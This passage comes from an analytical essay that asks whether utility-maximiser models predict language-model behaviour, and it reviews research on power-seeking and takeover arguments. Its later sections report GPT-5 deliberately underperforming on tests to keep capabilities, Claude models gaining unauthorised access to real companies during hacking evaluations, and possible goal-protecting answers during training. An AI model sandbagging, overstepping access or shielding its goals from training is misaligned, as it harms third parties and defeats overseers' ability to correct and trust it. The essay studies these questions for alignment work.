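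The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The instructions described a competition and included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry was the best. In one version, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promise.

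More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the rest (uncertainty range 48.7 to 53.6 per cent), so the preference may have made no difference. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes did not raise the win rate, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than a competition with no prize.

The model's work had plenty of room for improvement. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize the same and added a plea to make a great effort, the resulting work won 76.8 per cent of the time. When they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its work won 61.2 per cent of the time.

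The obvious objection is that the models had little reason to believe the promise. A sponsor is unlikely to cure 1,000 terminally ill people in return for a good essay, and the internet is full of advice about offering chatbots imaginary rewards. Zhou and Ackerman rule out several other explanations but not this one. Disbelief would not fully explain why an expected-utility maximiser didn't write a better essay, though. If extra effort has no downside for the model, even a one-in-a-million chance that the sponsor is real is sufficient reason to make it. But if the model also slightly prefers brevity, such a small chance may not justify an extra paragraph.

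The models did worse work when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful if they succeeded. Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, this work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. The models may have believed the promise and held back, or the mention of harm may have triggered a reluctance they learned in safety training, whether or not they thought the harm would happen.

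A more ordinary explanation for the main result is that developers train assistants to do a job properly whoever benefits. Such an assistant may still have strong preferences, as may a translator who works equally well for clients they like and clients they dislike. But if the models work this way, their effort depends mostly on what the user has asked for, which the fitted utilities leave out.

A more convincing experiment would use rewards that a model could check, such as extra computing time for the task it is doing, or donations from experimenters with a public record of paying. The experimenters should also ask the model to estimate how likely they are to deliver the reward.

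### Preferences that change with the setting

Researchers can avoid unbelievable rewards by inferring preferences from the decisions that a task already requires. For *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave language models information about patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. Each model estimated the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate conversation, either diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred the decision. The researchers then inferred which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained the model's decisions.

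For example, suppose that a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5, and that the patient has a 30 per cent chance of being ill. The expected costs are

- diagnose as ill: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- diagnose as healthy: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2
- defer: 0.5

so the best choice is to defer. If a deferral cost 0.9, it would be better to diagnose the patient as ill.

The inferred costs accounted for 61 to 82 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they were using, the stated costs accounted for only 24 to 60 per cent. The first range is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers fitted the costs to the same decisions, and because some models deferred almost every time, a pattern that is easy to fit.

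Yamin and colleagues then included a probability of illness in the request for a decision. This made the models' decisions much more consistent, and the fitted costs now accounted for 85 to 100 per cent of them. But the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost, even when the probability in the request was the model's own estimate. In the rational-agent model, information about probabilities should change an agent's beliefs but not its utilities. Yamin and colleagues used that assumption to predict how much the correct probabilities would improve each model's decisions, and their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they allowed the costs to change as well, the correlation was 0.75.

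A poor decision can also have nothing to do with preferences. Someone who contributes little to a shared project may be selfish or may not have thought about next month. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated both kinds of cause together. They described an agent's preferences as

U = m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + e · E

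where X is the agent's money, Y is its partner's money and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e say how much the agent cares about money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of its concern for money that goes to its partner. (The formula leaves out a constant that only sets the scale.) A second set of numbers describes how the agent falls short of maximising U, for instance by looking only one round ahead, repeating its last move or choosing at random.

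One of their games shows how a player's choice can reveal the value of *a*. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner, and the player ignores equality and the environment. The player loses 0.4 tokens for each one contributed, so a player with *a* = 0 keeps the token. With *a* = 0.5, contributing is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 per token, so the player contributes.

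Abels and colleagues tested three open models of about 30 billion parameters. In 15 preference tests, ten established and five designed for the study, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and their partner's. In the games, the weight they gave their partner was close to zero, and they usually gave the environment less weight than in the tests. Poor planning cannot fully explain the difference, because it remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan.

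But Abels and colleagues were able to use results from one game to help predict choices in another. They told the models to play characters with different priorities, such as caring only about equality. They then used the numbers fitted to each character in one game, without adjustment, to predict its choices in a second. These predictions were generally at least as accurate as predictions made from the character's instructions by assuming perfect play. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that one function can carry over to a new task. However, the two games were closely related, each lasted at most five rounds, and the models were told in advance what rule their partner would follow.

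The models may well have a single goal, which is always to do what the situation seems to call for, such as being generous in a questionnaire and winning in a game. But this predicts very little unless we can say beforehand what a model will think a new situation calls for.

Even the wording of a question can change a model's choice. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), Wang and Zhang had 82 models imagine a vote by everyone alive. People who choose A survive, and people who choose B survive only if enough others choose B. Wang and Zhang began one version of the question by stating that you will survive if you choose A. In the other, they emphasised that everyone will survive if most people choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first version and 68.8 per cent with the second. Mistral's models switched from never choosing B to always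 choosing it, while DeepSeek's rate rose only from 25 to 35 per cent.

This may be consistent with the rational-agent model, even though the possible results are the same, because the best vote depends on how other people will vote. If everyone reads the version that makes B sound like the natural choice, it is reasonable to expect more votes for B, which gives a voter who cares about others more reason to vote for B too. The wording may therefore have changed the models' beliefs about how others would vote, rather than what the models wanted. Wang and Zhang could check this by asking the models to predict the result before voting.

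Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, also report that small changes to a scenario often reversed a model's choice, but some of their comparisons are loose. In one, they asked a model whether people in general care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, then had it choose a partner for a man called Peter. A model could answer these questions differently without contradicting itself.

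### Does a model fail in the same way every time?

An AI that competently pursued the wrong goal would presumably go wrong in much the same way whenever it did the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on each task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

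error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means that the model always makes the same mistakes, and a score close to 1 means that its mistakes are almost entirely unpredictable. Suppose that three programming agents each write many versions of a program that has to pass two tests. If we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and average over the two tests, their scores are:

| Agent | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
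|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nearly reliable | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues used this method for real programming tasks and a similar one for multiple-choice questions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The models' error-incoherence was higher when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

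Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. Deliberately letting models reason for longer had a much smaller effect, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence, but an agent cannot average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

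Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As they made these networks larger, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks improved more at identifying the right target than at moving towards it consistently.

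From these results, they predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. More capable models have since replaced all the ones they tested, and a noisy trend within one model family is weak evidence about much larger models.

The measure can also rate a better agent as less coherent. The nearly reliable agent in the table is the best of the three but has the highest error-incoherence. If an agent passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that improves from never solving a hard problem to solving it 40 per cent of the time will therefore score as less coherent. This may partly explain why larger models were less coherent on the hardest questions, but it doesn't explain why they were more coherent on the easy ones. Comparisons between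 attempts with similar accuracy, such as the long and short attempts at the same question, are more informative.

A deeper objection is that bias and variance measure distance from the experimenter's target, which might differ from the model's own goal. Suppose a model's goal is to look less capable than it is by getting half its answers wrong. If it picks different questions to fail each time, it achieves its goal perfectly, but the measure classifies many of its errors as incoherent. Conversely, a broken program that always answers "A" has no variance, but we would not say it is pursuing a goal.

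Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias is defined only relative to a target. They chose tasks for which they thought the training objective matched what the developers wanted, and they worry that a mismatch between the two would cause most of the errors in more capable models. So their experiments mostly concern how models fail at what they were trained to do, and provide much less evidence about a model that has learned to pursue a different goal.

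They also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves from one state to the next as it writes, and almost none of the possible systems that do this optimise a fixed objective. But whether a language model does so depends on which systems training tends to find. Programs that play good chess are also extremely rare among possible programs, and engineers produce them regularly.

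### Predicting conduct in long tasks

In a direct test, researchers would fit one utility function to a model's choices across many kinds of short tasks, including questionnaires, games and medical decisions. They would then record its predictions for tasks that take days, such as running a shop or maintaining a large program. Each long task would contain conflicts whose results the model could see, such as between finishing early and checking for faults, or between the owner's profit and honesty towards customers. The function would have to assign utility to results rather than to the model's own actions, because a function over actions could fit any behaviour, as it does for the twitching robot. The researchers would also need to measure the model's abilities separately to avoid mistaking errors for preferences.

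The single function should then compete with other descriptions of the same model. One rival would use a separate utility function for each kind of task. Another would say only that the model follows its instructions and has certain habits. The researchers could compare them by the probability that each gave to what the model actually did. If the single function gave each actual choice a probability of 70 per cent, and a rival gave it 80 per cent, then after 100 choices the evidence would favour the rival by

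(0.8 / 0.7)^100 ≈ 630,000 to 1

If a single utility function described a model's choices better than separate functions for each kind of job, we could predict what the model would do in an unfamiliar job from what it had done elsewhere. If the separate functions were much better, we would have to see how the model behaved in each kind of job before we could predict what it would do there.

How well a single utility function predicts a model's behavior should also depend on the length of the task. If long tasks force a model to resolve its conflicting drives, as some think, the function should predict better as tasks grow from an hour to a month. If Hägele and colleagues are right that errors accumulate, it should predict worse.

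## Whether forecasts of self-preservation and power-seeking depend on the model

Even if no single utility function predicts what an AI will do, some forecasts based on the rational-agent model could still come true. A robot fetching coffee has a reason to resist being switched off on the way because, as Russell has pointed out, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Having this reason requires a goal and some foresight, but not complete preferences or a goal that outlasts the errand. If we expect the robot to hide its intentions for months, we also have to assume that it has the same goal on every errand. And if we expect it to keep gathering resources after delivering the coffee, as Bostrom's AI keeps counting its 32 paperclips, we have to assume that no result is ever good enough for it.

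Language models have already protected themselves in modest ways. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo also found that the goals in the model's instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was.

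### From a useful thing to a catastrophe

The argument that AI could take power from humanity needs much more than this. Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini surveyed the arguments for catastrophic risk in 2024. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites their survey for the view that the argument from power-seeking is one of the two most central, and names the singularity hypothesis as the other. Thorstad sets out the power-seeking argument in a version by Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

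1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. This will end in the disempowerment of all humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

None of these claims refers to a utility function. People use the rational-agent model when they defend the claim that misaligned agents will seek power, usually by arguing that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad objects that an agent might not pursue everything useful to it, and might seek power without disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, out of concern for other people's welfare and the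 rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without obliterating all their competitors.

An expected-utility maximiser could be equally restrained if its utility function gave enough weight to other people. So whether an agent would seize power regardless of the consequences depends on its utility function, not just on whether it is a maximiser.

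### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove that most goals would give an agent a reason to seek power. Suppose, for example, that a robot has two buttons. The left button shuts it down permanently. The right button opens a door to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot has to pick one and stay there. Its goal depends only on where it ends up.

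Let the rewards for the four end states be 10, 5, 2 and 0, in some order. There are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so the right button is the better choice in

18 / 24 = 75 per cent

of cases. The result is the same for any four different numbers. We therefore don't need to know how large the rewards are, as long as each end state is equally likely to get the highest.

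Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take a reward function, reassign its values to the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. They define the power an agent has in a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the highest total reward that the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ, and E is the average over possible reward functions. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number, and the corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

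The theorem has demanding assumptions. It assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which one it is in, and that its policy is optimal for its reward function. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards along the way make no difference. If the corridor had a random reward of its own and the robot cared only about the next moment, it would press each button half the time. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which gaining power is not optimal for most reward functions. They prove nothing about people, but they conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons would gather resources and leave less for other agents.

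The result also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the left button led to nine dreams, the robot would press it in 9 out of 12 cases. By this reasoning, engineers could keep AI harmless by offering it enough dreams. We could object that a clever agent would see all the dreams as much the same, but then we can no longer infer anything from shutdown being only one state.

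The reply seems right, but it also applies to the rooms. An agent that sees no difference between the three rooms has only two outcomes to choose from, and the odds are even. To use the theorem, we have to know which differences matter to the agent. We need to know the same about somebody who flies to Paris and back before we can decide whether they have wasted their money.

### Agents that do not optimise

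*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, because hardly any real system is optimal. In its example, the video-game character Pac-Man has three possible outcomes: a ghost kills him, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, so a maximiser dies in a third of cases.

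A satisficer that picks at random among all the ends worth at least 5 also dies in a third of cases on average. Death is worth at least 5 in four of the six orders, and in those the satisficer picks it half the time. A program that ignores the values and picks an end at random dies just as often on average.

The forecast depends on whether we can *retarget* the system by changing its settings. Suppose each setting that leads to death can be reshuffled in n ways that lead to survival, and all the resulting settings are different. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many settings then lead to survival as to death. The theorem does not apply to a program that runs into the ghost whatever its settings.

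So the tendency to survive does not depend on expected-utility maximisation. But the theorem also covers the program that picks at random, which isn't trying to survive and wouldn't look for another route if a ghost blocked its way. People who worry about power-seeking AI expect it to overcome obstacles, including human resistance, and counting settings gives no reason to expect that.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be easier to retarget. This is plausible for the tasks an AI can do, since developers want one system that can do many. It is less plausible for the rest of its behaviour. If developers managed to train a model to accept shutdown whatever its task, giving it a new task would not make it resist shutdown, just as giving a new goal to the program that always runs into the ghost would not make it avoid the ghost.

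The same paper warns against treating a reward function as the trained agent's goal. Turner has since said that the first paper makes this mistake much more strongly, and he considers its focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment work.

### What an agent with random desires would do

Gallow uses decision theory to study the same question, imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. If Sia makes a single choice between two options with different expected results, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize the world's power stations. With three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves little to chance. This is because a gamble's value is the average of many random values, which is seldom the highest available, whereas an option with a predictable outcome may have an extremely high value.

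Sia also tends to choose options that lead to further choices. Suppose somebody offers it a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it accepts one. The first prize has only one chance in five of being Sia's favourite, so Sia declines it 80 per cent of the time. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' result for the robot that can choose between three rooms.

Gallow denies that this amounts to seeking survival or power. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing may lead to more choices. The example depends on the safe option leaving Sia with nothing more to decide, whereas staying alive usually brings more decisions. But Gallow also suggests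 that getting rid of humans might leave Sia with fewer decisions to make, since other agents tend to force decisions on us.

Gallow and Turner also describe goals differently. Turner's robot cares only about states, while Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care about what it does to reach them. Sia might prefer calculating digits of π to taking a break to collect more computers. Gallow concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence is "mostly false" but has some truth in it.

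*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends more of the thesis, but explicitly assumes that agents maximise expected utility. On this account, an agent's power is the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the position with the wider range. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would take a small risk to get it.

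Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. To see why, suppose a robot will end up in one of four cities, and has to choose between two tickets:

- With the red ticket, it rules out one city and goes to one of the other three at random.
- With the blue ticket, it names a city and has a 1/2 chance of going there and a 1/6 chance of going to each of the others.

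A robot values each city it likes at 1 and every other city at 0. If it likes all the cities but one, it can expect 1 from the red ticket and 5/6 from the blue. If it likes only one city, it can expect 1/3 from the red and 1/2 from the blue. To predict which ticket it will choose, we have to know whether it likes most of the cities or only one.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser can do better, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. But the result may be of little use for predicting what AI will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky. Power also need not come at anyone's expense. Friends ordering a pizza all have absolute power over it if each would go along with any topping another suggested.

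The forecast that an agent will seek absolute power depends more on the rational-agent model than the forecast that it will avoid shutdown does. A satisficer that can already meet its standard gains nothing from ruling the world, but it may still need to stay switched on.

### Trained goals are not random

All these results treat an AI's goals as if they were drawn at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, then 75 per cent of the ways to reassign these four values rank a crime highest, just as 75 per cent of reward functions favoured the robot's right-hand button. But this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime, because genes and upbringing do not assign values at random, and training does not assign an AI's goals at random either.

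This is a good objection to predicting an AI's behaviour from a count alone, but it doesn't establish that training gives AI good goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn goals that conflict with human interests, keep these goals in new situations, and seek power to achieve them. Their forecast depends on learned goals persisting outside training, but not on goals being random or on a theorem about random goals.

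Thorstad doubts that such goals would go wrong badly enough to be catastrophic, partly because language models understand what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave moral reasons. Thorstad adds that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and leave the treasure chests unopened. However, the model that Arghal and colleagues tested was drawn to keys it didn't need, so a model's ability to explain a mistake is weak evidence that it won't make it. Thorstad is still right that an attraction to keys is nowhere near catastrophic.

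### Break-ins during tests

More serious evidence came in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models, which lacked the safeguards of the public versions, were doing hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. TechSpot reports that the incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how often a model would break in if it could, because most runs probably gave it no opportunity.

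In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined these incidents and a fourth. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

The models' assigned tasks explain most of this. An AI with a lasting desire for power would have had reason to hide what it had done and keep its access for later. But the tasks alone don't explain the recklessness. Suppose a model values finishing an exercise at 1 and breaking into a real company at −100. It should stop as soon as it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the company is real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that the most recent case was the only one in which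 a model recognised that its target was real and stopped without being prompted. Anthropic cautioned against drawing conclusions from isolated incidents.

Anthropic describes a separate incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. We can't tell from this alone whether the model understood that its actions could affect real people.

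To find out, experimenters could replay such a scenario and tell the model that its target is a real, unrelated person. If the model believed them and attacked just as often, mistaken beliefs would not explain the attacks. If it also answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful, one utility function would be hard to fit to both its answers and its attacks. A learned disposition to persist at difficult tasks would explain both better, since a question about harm wouldn't activate it.

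Experimenters could also cancel an exercise once a model has gained access to a simulated company. A model whose goal came from the task should then stop using the access, while a model with a lasting goal that the access would serve has a reason to keep it, at least when it thinks nobody is watching. If a reckless character explains the model's behaviour, the model should also cut corners in unrelated work, such as bookkeeping. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, which is independently investigating the incidents, access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. These transcripts may show whether the recklessness is more general.

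### Reasoning about tests and training

GPT-5's deliberate failures in tests are closer to what Omohundro predicted, because they could affect how developers change the model. A goal set by the task may explain them, since Apollo Research found that the goals in the instructions affected how deceptive the model was. But the model might also have a lasting goal of its own, or it might have learned the character of a loyal assistant who wants to stay useful to its developers.

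Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by repeating the tests without giving the model any long-term goal. If it still failed on purpose, a goal from the instructions would not be the reason. They could then tell the model that its developers wanted it to lose the ability. A loyal assistant should stop protecting the ability, but a model that needed it for its own goal would still have a reason to fail.

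A model might also try to protect its goals, not just its abilities. Suppose a model that values honesty disagrees with the answer it thinks a grader expects. It could give the expected answer anyway so that training doesn't change its honesty. But training rewards expected answers, so a model could also give one out of habit. To tell the difference, experimenters could ask the model many similar questions with the same expected answers, varying only whether they tell it that its answers will be used for training. A habit of pleasing the grader should produce the same answers in both conditions. If the model gave the expected answer more often when it thought its answers would be used for training, that would be evidence of goal protection. If it did so to protect its honesty but not, say, its habit of writing short paragraphs, we would also learn something about which traits it values.

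But a model may not believe what experimenters tell it about training. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model had come to reason so elaborately about tests and rewards in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. A model can also recognise a test of its alignment and still be wrong about which behaviour earns the reward. So if the model gave the same answers in both conditions, the experimenters would have to check whether it had believed them before concluding that it wasn't protecting a goal.
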